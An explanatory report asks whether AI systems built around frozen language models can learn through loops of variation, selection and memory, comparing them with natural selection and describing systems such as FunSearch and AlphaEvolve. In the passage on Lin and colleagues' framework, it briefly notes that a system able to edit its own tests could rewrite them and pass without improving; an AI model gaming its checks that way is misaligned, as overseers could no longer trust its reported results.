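# Can an AI System Learn While Its Model Stays Frozen? Variation, Selection and Memory as a Learning Algorithm

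## What it means for a system to learn when its model does not change

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Each model is a network of simple units, and every connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one affects the other. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network produces good continuations. Later rounds of training adjust the weights again so that the model answers questions usefully and declines some requests.

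Developers stop adjusting a model's weights when they release it. Weights that then stay fixed while people use the model are called frozen weights. Telling a chatbot that it did a good or terrible job does not change them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, gives two reasons why this is a good thing. If every piece of feedback changed the model, hostile users could teach it to be racist. A network that trains on something new also tends to abruptly overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, so even feedback from well-meaning users would eventually make the model lose its original training.

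A frozen model can still change its behaviour within a conversation. For each reply, the software feeds the model the exchange so far, and the model computes its next words from that text and its weights. If the user corrects a mistake, the correction becomes part of the input, and later replies usually reflect it even though the weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits how much the model can learn this way. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, could take in about two million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 25 novels. A new conversation starts with an empty window and the same weights, so the old exchange cannot affect it.

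Many chat products still seem to remember their users, because they save notes in a separate database and put the relevant ones back into the model's input. Transformer compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin, and concludes that a model with such notes still cannot learn from its mistakes. The comparison is good, but whether the conclusion follows depends on whether the learner is the model alone or the model together with its notes.

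Some methods fall between freezing a model and retraining it. Low-rank adaptation adds a small set of trainable weights to a fixed model, and Google's Titans design includes a small memory module whose weights update during use while the core model stays fixed. Both methods train some weights, so neither keeps the weights frozen in the strict sense.

This report tests the claim that an AI system with frozen weights cannot learn. The claim's best-known proponents are the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward). In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), Patel wrote that language models do not get better over time as a person would. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from that September, he summarized Sutton as holding that such models cannot learn on the job. Both think these models lack continual learning,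 the ability to keep improving from experience throughout use.

### A loop around a fixed model

Language models now do much of their work inside a scaffold, the code, prompts and tools that turn a model into an agent able to run programs, save files and try again. One kind of scaffold matters most here. In outline it is a short program:

```
record = starting material
repeat until the budget runs out:
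    context   = select(record)              # earlier results to build on
    candidate = generator(task, context)    # frozen weights
    score     = scorer(candidate)
    record    = update(record, candidate, score)
```

The generator, usually a language model, proposes new candidates. The scorer grades each candidate; it might be a program that runs the proposed code and times it, a proof checker, or the environment the agent is working in. The record is what the system keeps from earlier attempts and uses in later ones, such as programs with their scores, notes, tools or finished proofs. A system with these parts and a rule for selecting among the results is a generate-and-select system. Natural selection has roughly this structure, with mutation as the generator and survival as the scorer.

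If `context` is always empty, the system does repeated sampling, where the model produces many independent candidates and the system keeps the best one. The code is nearly the same, but the thousandth candidate is drawn from the same distribution as the first.

Nothing in the loop touches the weights. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a compact way of writing this down. In slightly simplified symbols, they describe a deployed system as a pair, $(M, S)$. $M$ is the model with its weights. $S$ is a stored state that persists from one task to the next and that the system can edit: tools, code, memories, structured knowledge. An update rule turns experience into a new pair:

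$$(M_{t+1}, S_{t+1}) = F(M_t, S_t, O_t)$$

Here $F$ is the update rule and $O_t$ stands for everything the system has observed up to task $t$, including its own actions, the error messages and any feedback. The rule may alter the weights, the stored state or both. Freezing the weights means that $M$ is the same at every step, which leaves a rule for the stored state alone:

$$S_{t+1} = F(M, S_t, O_t)$$

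The model now appears only on the right-hand side, because it can help work out what the change should be. Whatever such a system gains from experience must be stored in $S$, the record of the loop above.

In Lin and colleagues' version, the system alternates between two phases. While it solves a task, its stored state is read-only. Afterwards, a separate agent called the evolver reviews batches of past attempts, diagnoses what went wrong and proposes an edit $\Delta_t$. A gate then either accepts the edit ($c_t = 1$) or rejects it and leaves the state unchanged ($c_t = 0$).

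Lin and colleagues ran this on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which agents carry out errands by writing code. The agent kept hitting the same error because it did not pass along its access token after logging in to an app. The evolver identified this pattern across several tasks and wrote a tool that stores the token and supplies it automatically. On a later errand, replying to a friend with film recommendations from a notes app, the agent with the evolved state finished in 8 steps and passed every check. An agent using a rival method, which saves workflows from past runs, took 29 steps and passed 88% of the checks. This is a single task, picked to illustrate the benefit of keeping a record. A model with enough time can work out the login procedure afresh on every errand, but Lin and colleagues call that wasteful when the same failure recurs, and would rather the system solve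 it once and reuse the solution.

The gate was less strict in practice than the formula might suggest. It checked that new code was valid and ran safely and that new entries had the right format, but not whether they helped. Even so, removing it did more damage than removing any other component the team tested, because broken tools then accumulated in the stored state. The framework also treats the tests as part of that editable state, so a system could rewrite its tests and pass them without getting any better.

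### Two definitions of learning

The standard definition of learning in machine learning comes from Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook, and Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning* reproduces it for students. A program learns from experience $E$ if its results on a class of tasks $T$, by a performance measure $P$, get better as $E$ grows. For a program that reads handwriting, $T$ might be recognising digits, $P$ the share it gets right and $E$ a set of labelled examples.

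Herbert Simon gave an older definition in *Why Should Machines Learn?* (1983). He counted as learning any adaptive change that lets a system do a task more efficiently and effectively the next time. The task may be the same one or another of the "tasks drawn from the same population", as quoted in Doyle (1988), *On Rationality and Learning*.

Neither definition mentions weights. Mitchell wrote of a computer program and Simon of a system, and a frozen model with a growing file of tools is both. Transformer describes learning as what happens when a model updates its weights. That is a fair description of how a neural network learns in training, but as a definition it would mean that a system with a frozen model could not learn, however much it improved.

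Simon's definition has the opposite fault of being too broad. Scott (1983) pointed out in *Learning* that a man who puts a new blade in his razor will shave better next time, but nobody would say that he or the razor had learned anything. Similarly, an AI agent hasn't learned when it does better because the company behind it swapped in a newer model or a programmer rewrote its prompt.

Scott preferred to define learning without mentioning performance. On his account, a system learns when it builds a representation of its past interactions with its environment that it can itself retrieve and interpret. The record in a generate-and-select system closely fits this definition, as do the tattoos in *Memento*, provided the man can read them. But the definition also covers an agent that rereads its notes and does no better for it. Scott accepted this because he thought that someone told in passing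 that the author was born on a Tuesday has learned something, even if it is useless. His definition is too weak for the dispute over frozen weights, since Patel and Sutton are talking about getting better at things.

Learning should require both an improvement of the kind Simon and Mitchell describe and that the improvement come from what the system has kept from its own experience. It also helps to specify the task, Mitchell's $T$. Scott mentions an early checkers program that practised against weak opponents and learned to beat them but got worse against strong ones, so whether it improved depends on which task is meant.

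### Search and learning

Even when both conditions are met, a successful search is easy to mistake for learning. For example, a lock with three wheels, each numbered 0 to 9, has 1,000 possible combinations. A machine that guesses at random and keeps no record will need 1,000 guesses on average to open it.

Now suppose the lock has a small window that shows how many wheels are set correctly. The machine starts at 000, turns the first wheel until the count changes, leaves that wheel at its correct digit and moves on to the next. It will open the lock within 28 tries. The window doesn't help a machine that ignores its past results. If that machine makes 28 independent random guesses, it has less than a 3% chance of opening the lock.

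This is a small generate-and-select loop. A scorer rates each guess, the record holds the best setting so far, and each new guess is a small variation on that setting. Yet the machine again needs up to 28 tries to open a second lock with an unrelated combination, and the hundredth lock is no easier. If $T$ is opening such locks and $P$ is the number of tries, then by Mitchell's definition the machine has not learned, even though it searched well on every lock.

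If it writes each combination down, it can reopen an old lock on the first try. This is learning under a literal reading of Simon's definition, which includes doing the same task better, but it seems a weak sense of the word. Doyle's useful rule for such cases is that storing a result counts as learning when deriving it again would take too much work. Most results are not worth memorising, because they will never come up again or are easy to work out afresh, and storing them only clutters the memory. Doyle's example is the key to a cipher. The key follows logically from what the codebreaker already has, but whoever finds it has still learned something.

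Not everyone would agree. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, separates systems that only become more efficient from systems whose knowledge changes. By that standard, a program that stores the result of a calculation it could have repeated has only become faster. The distinction matters in mathematics, where a candidate's score follows from the candidate itself, so a scorer in a sense adds only computing time. Doyle's rule seems the better guide there, because a result that takes thousands of attempts to find is out of reach in practice until someone finds it.

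The lock machine can improve on a list of combinations by recording what locks have in common. Suppose the manufacturer never uses a digit above 4. After a few dozen locks, the machine could detect this, add it to the record and stop trying the higher digits. It would then need at most 13 tries, instead of 28, to open a lock it has never seen. This is learning by Mitchell's definition as well as Simon's, and the machine only had to record a fact about locks in general rather than about one lock. Detecting the pattern was itself a kind of search. Doyle cites an earlier paper by Mitchell, from 1982, that treats generalisation as a search for the right general rule. So showing that a system searches does not show that it fails to learn. Whether it learns depends on what it finds and whether that helps with the next problem.

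### Four questions

Systems built around frozen models differ widely, and a yes or no answer to "does it learn?" leaves out most of what is interesting about them. We can ask four narrower questions about each one.

If a system is learning, its earlier results change its later attempts. This does not happen in repeated sampling, or in a system that saves every result but never feeds any back to the generator. A direct test is to erase the saved results partway through a run and see whether later results get worse.

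One test of learning is whether the system beats the same number of independent attempts, since more attempts produce better results even without learning. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 500. A steadily climbing chart of the best score so far is therefore poor evidence that the record helps. The fair comparison gives repeated sampling the same budget, but it is often missing. Lin and colleagues compared their system with two rival methods and with the plain agent, but not with a plain agent that could use the evolver's share of the computing for extra attempts.

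*Does the gain transfer?* Transfer means improvement on problems that were not part of the experience that produced it. The first lock machine showed none. Lin and colleagues tested for it by letting the system build up its stored state on 50 AppWorld tasks and then measuring it on 50 others. With Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 doing the tasks, the share completed rose from 32% to 64%. Part of that gain may be a stronger model's ability passed to a weaker one in writing, because the evolver that wrote the tools was the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Sonnet 4.5 both wrote the tools and did the tasks, the share rose from 86% to 90%, a gain of two tasks out of 50, although it had less room to improve.

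Gains accumulate when they serve as the starting point for further gains. The lock machine accumulates gains within a single lock, where it keeps each correct digit in place while it works on the next, but it starts from nothing on each new lock. Lin and colleagues ran their evolver for up to twelve rounds, and its performance kept rising while the rival workflow method soon levelled off. That rise does not establish accumulation, because a dozen unrelated tools that each fix a different fault would produce the same curve as a dozen tools that each depend on the one before. Telling the two cases apart requires checking the record for tools that call earlier tools or programs that descend from earlier programs.

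## Natural selection as a learning algorithm

A population of bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic without any single bacterium learning anything. A cell that happens to carry a helpful mutation survives the drug and divides while the cells around it die, and after enough generations most of the population descends from that cell. Each cell keeps the genes it started with, apart from occasional mutations, but the population improves because the helpful genes become more common.

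In this generate-and-select loop, mutation generates variants, and in sexual species so does recombination, which gives offspring a new mixture of their parents' genes. The record is the living population's gene pool, and later attempts start from it because every newborn is a variation on parents that lived long enough to breed. Such a population learns by Simon's and Mitchell's definitions, since past exposure to the drug makes it better at surviving the drug. Some researchers go further and hold that the equations of natural selection are the same as those of well-known learning algorithms.

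### Selection and Bayes' rule

Biologists often model selection in a large population with the replicator equation. Suppose that type $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of the population and has fitness $f_i$, the average number of offspring that each of its members leaves. Its share in the next generation is

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i \, f_i}{\bar f}, \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean fitness of the whole population. Types with above-average fitness grow and the rest shrink.

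Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. If $P(H_i)$ is the probability of hypothesis $H_i$ before some evidence $E$ arrives, then its probability afterwards is

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{P(E)}, \qquad P(E) = \sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E \mid H_j)$$

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, independently pointed out that the two formulas have the same form. They match term by term:

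| Replicator equation | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| Current share of a type, $x_i$ | Prior probability of a hypothesis, $P(H_i)$ |
| Fitness of the type, $f_i$ | Likelihood of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, $P(E \mid H_i)$ |
| Mean fitness, $\bar f$ | Overall probability of the evidence, $P(E)$ |
| Share in the next generation, $x_i'$ | Posterior probability, $P(H_i \mid E)$ |

For example, a population might have three types, A, B and C, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fitness of 1, 2 and 4. The mean fitness is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.9$, so type C's share grows from 0.2 to $0.8 / 1.9$, or about 0.42, in one generation. Repeating the calculation with the new shares gives the shares after the second generation.

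| | A (fitness 1) | B (fitness 2) | C (fitness 4) | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.90 |
| After one generation | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.421 | 2.58 |
| After two generations | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.653 | 3.20 |

Now suppose a gambler thinks a coin lands heads 20%, 40% or 80% of the time and gives these hypotheses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The coin lands heads twice in a row. The gambler's probabilities after each toss equal the shares in the table, because the likelihoods are in the same ratio as the fitness values, 1 to 2 to 4.

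The match also lets us measure how much a population has learned. Statisticians measure what a Bayesian gains from evidence, in bits, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old, $\sum_i x_i' \log_2 (x_i'/x_i)$. Compared with its starting shares, the population above has gained about 0.23 bits after one generation and 0.81 after two. The gain would be 2.32 bits if only type C remained.

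Bayes' rule is a special case of the replicator equation. As Harper notes, a type's fitness may depend on the whole mix of the population. For example, a rare camouflage pattern might work well until it becomes common and predators learn to spot it. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood of two heads under one hypothesis does not depend on how probable the gambler thinks the other hypotheses are.

The equation has no term for anything new. Type C's share in the example approaches 1, the mean fitness approaches 4, and the process stops there. A type D with a fitness of 8 would do better, but if nobody in the population is of type D, its share stays at zero, because zero multiplied by 8 is zero. Bayes' rule has the same limitation, since no evidence can raise a hypothesis that starts with zero probability. Shalizi therefore describes Bayesian updating as selection without variation. He proved that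 even when every hypothesis on the list is false, under certain conditions the probability still moves to the ones closest to the truth, but it can't move to one that isn't on the list.

A statistician can try to get around this by starting with a very long list, but a population cannot contain every possible type, because even a stretch of DNA 100 letters long has about $10^{60}$ possible versions. Selection can only reweight the types that exist, so a population needs a supply of new ones to keep improving.

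The best-known result of this kind links sexual populations to the multiplicative weights update algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among several options. Each option has a weight. After every round, the algorithm multiplies the weight by $1 + \varepsilon q$, where $q$ is the option's payoff and $\varepsilon$ is a small step size, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) showed that when differences in fitness are small, the standard equations for a sexual population are those of a game in which each gene is a player that follows this rule. A gene's options are its variants (alleles), and an allele's payoff is how well it does on average with the current mix of partner genes. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, proved a version that holds for fitness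 differences of any size. They also found that the quantity Chastain and colleagues thought such a population maximises follows simply from the process settling down, so it does not point to a special advantage of sex. The biologist Nick Barton told Quanta Magazine, for *The Game Theory of Life* (2014), that he did not think the result gives us the algorithm behind the diversity of life on Earth.

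The model in the earlier proof, *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), also omits mutation. Chastain and colleagues hoped that the algorithm's tendency to spread its weight might help explain how species stay diverse. Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity*, proved nearly the opposite for organisms with one copy of each gene. In their two-gene model, selection eliminates all but one allele of each gene from almost every starting point. They concluded that mutation and other processes must preserve diversity against selection.

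### What a population can learn from fitness alone

A theory of evolution as learning therefore has to include variation, and the computer scientist Leslie Valiant built one that does. In *Evolvability* (2009), he asked which biological mechanisms can evolve with a realistic number of organisms and generations, and which are too complex. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan, 2010) presents the model most clearly.

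An organism's mechanism is a function $r$ that takes in the current conditions $x$ and gives one of two responses, $+1$ or $-1$. For instance, $x$ might list which proteins are present in a cell, and the response might be to make another protein or not. Some ideal function $f$ gives the most beneficial response in every situation. The performance of $r$ is its correlation with the ideal, averaged over the situations the organism meets:

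$$\mathrm{Perf}_f(r) = \mathbb{E}_x[f(x)\,r(x)] = 1 - 2\Pr[r(x) \neq f(x)]$$

An organism that always responds correctly scores 1, one that responds at random scores about 0, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

In each generation, the current function produces a limited number of mutants, and each mutant receives an average score over a sample of situations. If any mutants beat the current function by more than a set margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, the next function comes from those that scored about the same, which always include the current one. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class, from any starting point, using resources that grow only polynomially with the number of inputs. For $n = 100$ inputs, polynomial growth such as $n^3$ gives a million, while exponential growth such as $2^n$ gives about $10^{30}$.

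In this model, evolution does better than the same number of independent attempts. Suppose an organism has 100 on-off settings, each with a correct position, and every correct setting adds a little to its fitness. Drawing whole organisms at random would take about $10^{30}$ attempts on average to get all 100 right. A lineage that starts with half of them right, flips one random setting at a time and keeps the change only if fitness rises needs about 450 mutants on average, because each success becomes the starting point for the next mutation.

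Fitness is the only feedback in the model. A mutant's score measures how well it did on average, but doesn't identify the situations it got wrong. Similarly, when an animal dies young, its lineage gets no information about which decision killed it.

How much does this restriction cost? Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, recalls an exact answer from his own earlier work. In Valiant's model, evolution can learn precisely what an algorithm can learn from correlational statistical queries. To make such a query, the learner picks any function $\phi$ of the conditions, with values between $-1$ and $1$, and asks how well it correlates with the ideal. The reply is a number $v$ that satisfies

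$$\left|\, v - \mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x)\,f(x)] \,\right| \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the permitted error. The learner never sees a single situation with its correct response.

One direction of the theorem is easy to see, because testing a mutant amounts to making a query in which $\phi$ is the mutant. The surprising direction is that evolution can simulate any algorithm that learns efficiently from such queries. The simulation needs a mutation scheme designed for the purpose, and the theorem doesn't show that real organisms mutate that way. It sets a limit on what evolution could do with well-chosen mutations.

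Evolution can still learn many kinds of rules within this limit. Valiant showed that it can learn to respond only when every condition on an unknown list holds, or when at least one does, provided all combinations of conditions are equally common. Kanade and colleagues showed that it can also learn rules that weight each input and respond when the total passes a threshold, for certain well-behaved distributions of inputs. They also proved that anything evolvable in this model remains evolvable when the ideal function changes slowly, as it would in a changing climate. Feldman found that evolution can learn more if organisms give graded responses and their fitness depends on the squared error.

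Natural selection cannot learn parity functions. A parity function has a hidden set of inputs, and the correct response depends on whether an even or odd number of them are on. Suppose the hidden set contains inputs 1 and 2, and an organism responds to input 1 alone. It is right whenever input 2 is off and wrong whenever input 2 is on, which is exactly half the time, so its performance is zero. The same holds for any two different parity functions when all combinations of inputs are equally common. An organism that has found 49 of 50 hidden inputs therefore does no better than one that guesses, and selection cannot favor its partial progress.

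Choosing queries more cleverly doesn't help much. Because parity functions are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of a query's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. If the permitted error is 0.01, a query can therefore give the learner useful information about fewer than 10,000 parity functions, and the reply may be zero for all the others. With 100 inputs there are about $10^{30}$ parity functions, so the learner needs more than $10^{26}$ queries in the worst case.

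Parity is difficult only because the cases are reduced to an average. A learner that sees individual cases can solve it easily. Each situation with its correct response gives an equation about which inputs belong to the hidden set, and with 100 inputs, a little over 100 random cases are usually enough to solve for the set.

It is hard to say how much this matters to biology, because few useful traits look like parity functions. The theory also covers only one stage of evolution towards one ideal function. Valiant suggests that life evolved through a long series of such stages, each with a new target within reach of what had already evolved.

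### How quickly selection gains information

Selection is slow even at learning what it can learn. *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues, 2023) measured how slow by comparing the Moran model, a standard model of evolution, with a purpose-built Bayesian learner. The Moran model keeps the population at a fixed size. At each step one individual reproduces, with a probability that depends on its fitness, and another dies at random. The population started with 500 individuals of type A and 500 of type B. The task was to work out which type was twice as fit as the other, and the correct answer was A. The paper treated A's share of the population as the population's confidence that A was fitter.

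The Bayesian learner kept an explicit probability outside the population. Before each step, it calculated the mixture of A and B that would make the next birth and death most informative and set the population to that mixture. It then observed a single step and updated its probability by Bayes' rule. As its certainty increased, the mixture it chose settled at 734 of type A and 266 of type B. Over 12,000 trials, its average confidence levelled off after about 100 steps, whereas the Moran population took about 10,000.

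The comparison behind the hundredfold difference favored the Bayesian learner. It started with the information that there were only two possible environments, and with the exact fitness of each type in both. It could also rearrange the population freely. Since each step is one birth and one death, 10,000 steps in a population of 1,000 are only about ten generations.

In another comparison, which seems more telling, Miller-Dickson and colleagues had a Bayesian learner watch the population change on its own, without choosing the mixture. They compared the learner's decisions with a simple majority vote of the population, and the two made errors at similar rates over the first 150 steps. So the population used most of the information it received, at least for that simple decision. Most of the Bayesian learner's advantage seems to have come from choosing its experiments.

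Selection cannot choose experiments in this sense, because it is always exploiting what it has found. As type A spreads, the population moves away from the mixtures that would reveal most about the environment and towards the one that leaves most offspring. One benefit is that the population's confidence fluctuated much less from trial to trial than the Bayesian learner's. Miller-Dickson and colleagues speculate that such caution may keep a real population from committing too early to the wrong type. Their model left out mutation, so it measures how fast selection sorts existing types, not how long a population must wait for a new one.

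### How past selection can shape later variation

The discussion so far has treated mutation as a fixed source of novelty. If it is fixed, adapting to past environments does not help a species adapt to new ones, just as the lock machine was no faster on its hundredth lock than on its first. *How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) argues that past adaptation can help, and that evolution may generalise as a learner does.

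Their argument starts from the fact that selection acts on bodies while mutation acts on genes. Development, the process in which genes switch each other on and off as an organism grows, connects the two. It gives random mutations non-random effects on the body. For example, a mutation that affects growth may lengthen both of an animal's legs, because the same genes help to build both. Genes also control these links between body parts, so the links can evolve. In *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015), Watson, Mills and colleagues argue more generally that variation, selection and inheritance are products of evolution as well as causes of it.

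Suppose that two traits must match, and that the environment sometimes favours both being large and sometimes both being small. Neither size is favoured over time, so selection on each trait separately has no lasting effect. But a genetic link that makes the traits change together is useful in both environments, so selection can strengthen it. Kounios says in a thesis that short-term selection on gene interactions works in the same way as a simple form of associative learning in neural networks, in which connections grow stronger between units that are often active together.

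The link changes what later mutations do. Without links, 20 such traits in ten matching pairs could form about a million combinations of large and small, nearly all of them useless. With the links, development produces only the 1,024 combinations in which every pair matches. If the next environment favors a matching combination that the species has never needed before, random mutation will now find it far sooner. This would be the same kind of transfer as when the lock machine learned that the manufacturer never used a digit above 4.

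The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) illustrates the idea with a puzzle about folding paper to cover a picture. Small improvements lead to a solution if each fold makes a triangle, but no series of folds will work if each makes a long thin rectangle. People learn from experience which building blocks suit a kind of problem, and the article proposes that evolution does too.

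Natural selection has no foresight, as many biologists would object, but neither does a learning algorithm. Kounios accepts as indisputable that selection cannot favour a structure for benefits it has not yet produced. A program that reads handwriting can cope with new letters because they resemble the ones it has already seen. Similarly, selection can favour a link between traits for its past benefits, and the link will keep helping as long as new environments share the structure of the old ones, but may be a hindrance if they don't.

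That makes the idea coherent, but it doesn't show how often evolution works this way. Watson and Szathmáry say only that the theory "might provide solutions" to several puzzles, and Watson and colleagues report that researchers still disagree on whether selection systematically improves a population's ability to evolve. The case for accumulation in natural selection is overwhelming, but the case for transfer rests on a plausible mechanism and a good analogy with neural networks.

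### What happens within a lifetime

Richard Sutton, one of the sceptics about learning in language models, had earlier criticised evolutionary methods. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, he and Andrew Barto set aside methods that evolve whole strategies because they ignore what happens within a lifetime. In noughts and crosses, for example, an evolutionary method has a program play many games with a fixed strategy, counts the wins, and keeps the strategy if it won often enough. The method doesn't use information about which positions came up or which moves decided the game. A winning strategy therefore gets credit for its blunders, and even for its plans for positions that never arose. A reinforcement learner revises its estimate of each position as it plays, so it can learn from a single bad move.

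The objection is sound, but it concerns only how efficiently evolution learns. Valiant's model expresses it mathematically, since a lineage in that model learns only from average scores. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that evolutionary methods can be effective when good strategies are common or easy to find, or when there is plenty of time. Life on Earth has had more than three billion years. Sutton and Barto also note that these methods have advantages when the learner can't sense the full state of its environment.

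Defenders can also point out that sex assigns some of the missing credit. In an asexual species, a good gene in a bad genome dies with it. Recombination tries each gene in many genomes over the generations, so the gene's success ultimately depends on its average effect. That average is the payoff in Chastain and colleagues' game. Recombination thus divides the credit for a life among the animal's genes, but still not among the decisions it made.

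Animals do learn from their decisions, using brains that natural selection produced. A young bird that eats a foul-tasting caterpillar will avoid the next one. Selection has favoured genes that build better learners, even though selection itself doesn't use the events of each life. What the bird learns doesn't enter its genes, so its chicks will have to learn about caterpillars for themselves unless it can teach them.

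### How loops around a language model differ

Organisms inherit the mechanisms that produce variation, so these mechanisms evolve too. Genes affect how often DNA mutates, how parents' genes recombine and how development turns a mutation into a changed body. A language model with frozen weights has no counterpart to this, and the system's experience can alter the model's proposals only through the text it reads. If that text includes the best earlier programs from the record, the model's next proposals will tend to resemble them, which biases later variation towards what has worked. Some agents also rewrite the code that selects what the model reads, which is closer to what happens in nature.

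The frozen model has a large head start in return. A random change to a working program nearly always breaks it, but a language model has learned from a large amount of human code which changes are likely to make sense. It therefore starts a new problem with good building blocks. It got them in training, though, so a system that does well from the start because of them hasn't yet learned anything in use.

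A language model can also read reports of what went wrong. When a program crashes, the error message usually identifies the line at fault and often the reason. When a test fails, the system can show the model the input, the output and the expected answer. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares evolution, which has to wait for a lucky mutation, with a human programmer, who can find the failing part, think about the cause and decide which repairs are worth trying. A language model that reads its error messages is more like the programmer in this respect. Lin and colleagues' evolver found the missing access token this way, which no average score would have revealed.

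Feldman's theorem shows how much this can help. Its limits apply to a learner that receives only averages, so they do not apply to a system whose model sees individual failures. Given a few hundred failed cases of a parity problem, a model could recognise the pattern and write a short program to solve the equations. The benefit depends on what the system's designers pass back to the model. If it receives only a score, it has to work out what went wrong by reading the candidates.

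## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: evolving programs with a fixed language model

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2023) describes FunSearch, an evolutionary system in which changes to programs come from a language model with frozen weights rather than from random mutation. The name refers to its search for functions, which are short pieces of computer code. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind. They used Codey, a Google model for writing code, and did not train it further on the problems they gave it, so anything FunSearch gained from experience had to be in its database of programs.

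### One cycle of FunSearch

The main test was the cap set problem, which uses a grid with three positions along each dimension. A cap set is a collection of grid points with no three in a line, where a line that leaves the grid on one side comes back in on the other. In two dimensions, the grid has nine points and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and mathematicians don't know the size of the largest cap set. When the paper came out, they had exact answers only up to six dimensions.

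FunSearch needs a scorer, which here counts the points in a finished cap set, and a starting program. The team wrote most of that program as a fixed skeleton, which begins with an empty set and keeps adding the point with the highest priority that does not complete a line. The only part that evolves is the function that gives each point its priority. The first version gives every point the same one. Each cycle then has four steps:

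1. FunSearch takes two earlier priority functions from its database, favouring those with high scores.
2. It writes them into a prompt in order of score, under the names `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, followed by the first line of an unwritten `priority_v2`.
3. The language model writes the third function.
4. The scorer runs the new function inside the skeleton. FunSearch discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid result, and otherwise stores it with its score.

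Earlier results make up most of every prompt, so they affect later attempts, but the model gets little other feedback. It can infer from the functions' names that the second beat the first, but not by how much or where either went wrong. FunSearch is therefore close to Valiant's model of evolution, in which a lineage learns only from average scores.

The choice in step 1 is random but weighted. FunSearch groups together functions that get the same scores on every test input, and it picks group $i$, with overall score $s_i$, with probability

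$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strict the choice is. If one group scores 10 points more than another, FunSearch is about 2.7 times as likely to pick the higher-scoring group when $T$ is 10, and about 7.4 times as likely when $T$ is 5. $T$ repeatedly falls as programs accumulate and then jumps back to its starting value, so selection grows stricter and then loosens again. Within a group, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

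A population can get stuck on programs that no small change improves. FunSearch therefore keeps several separate populations, called islands, and builds each prompt from programs on a single island. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. The team typically ran 15 copies of the language model and 150 scorers at once, and the published results took on the order of a million samples from the model.

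FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. This was larger than any known before, so the model cannot have just reproduced it from its training data. But only 4 of 140 runs found one that large. Each run built on its own earlier programs but not on those of any other run, so the 140 runs together amounted to repeated sampling.

FunSearch also improved a long-standing lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension. If $c_n$ is the size of the largest cap set in $n$ dimensions, the capacity is the upper limit of $c_n^{1/n}$ over all $n$. The 512-point set only shows that the capacity is at least $512^{1/8}$, or about 2.181, and mathematicians had already proved a lower bound of 2.2180 with larger constructions. FunSearch raised this to 2.2184 by evolving a related kind of set, which describes how to combine small cap sets into big ones. The next improvement needed researchers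 to read the winning program, notice a symmetry in how it treated the coordinates, and restrict the search to symmetric sets. That search raised the bound to 2.2202, still far below the best upper bound of 2.756.

### What AlphaEvolve added

Google DeepMind announced a successor to FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025 (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). It uses the same loop, but nearly every part is stronger. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines, in any programming language. Gemini 2.0 Flash produces many ideas quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes better ones. The prompt contains several earlier programs with their scores and usually the output from running them, as well as any equations, papers or advice the user supplies. With these changes, AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples,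 while FunSearch needed around a million.

AlphaEvolve can also evolve the instructions in its prompts, by asking the model to suggest instructions and storing them in a second database, where they evolve alongside the programs. This roughly resembles the way organisms evolve their own sources of variation.

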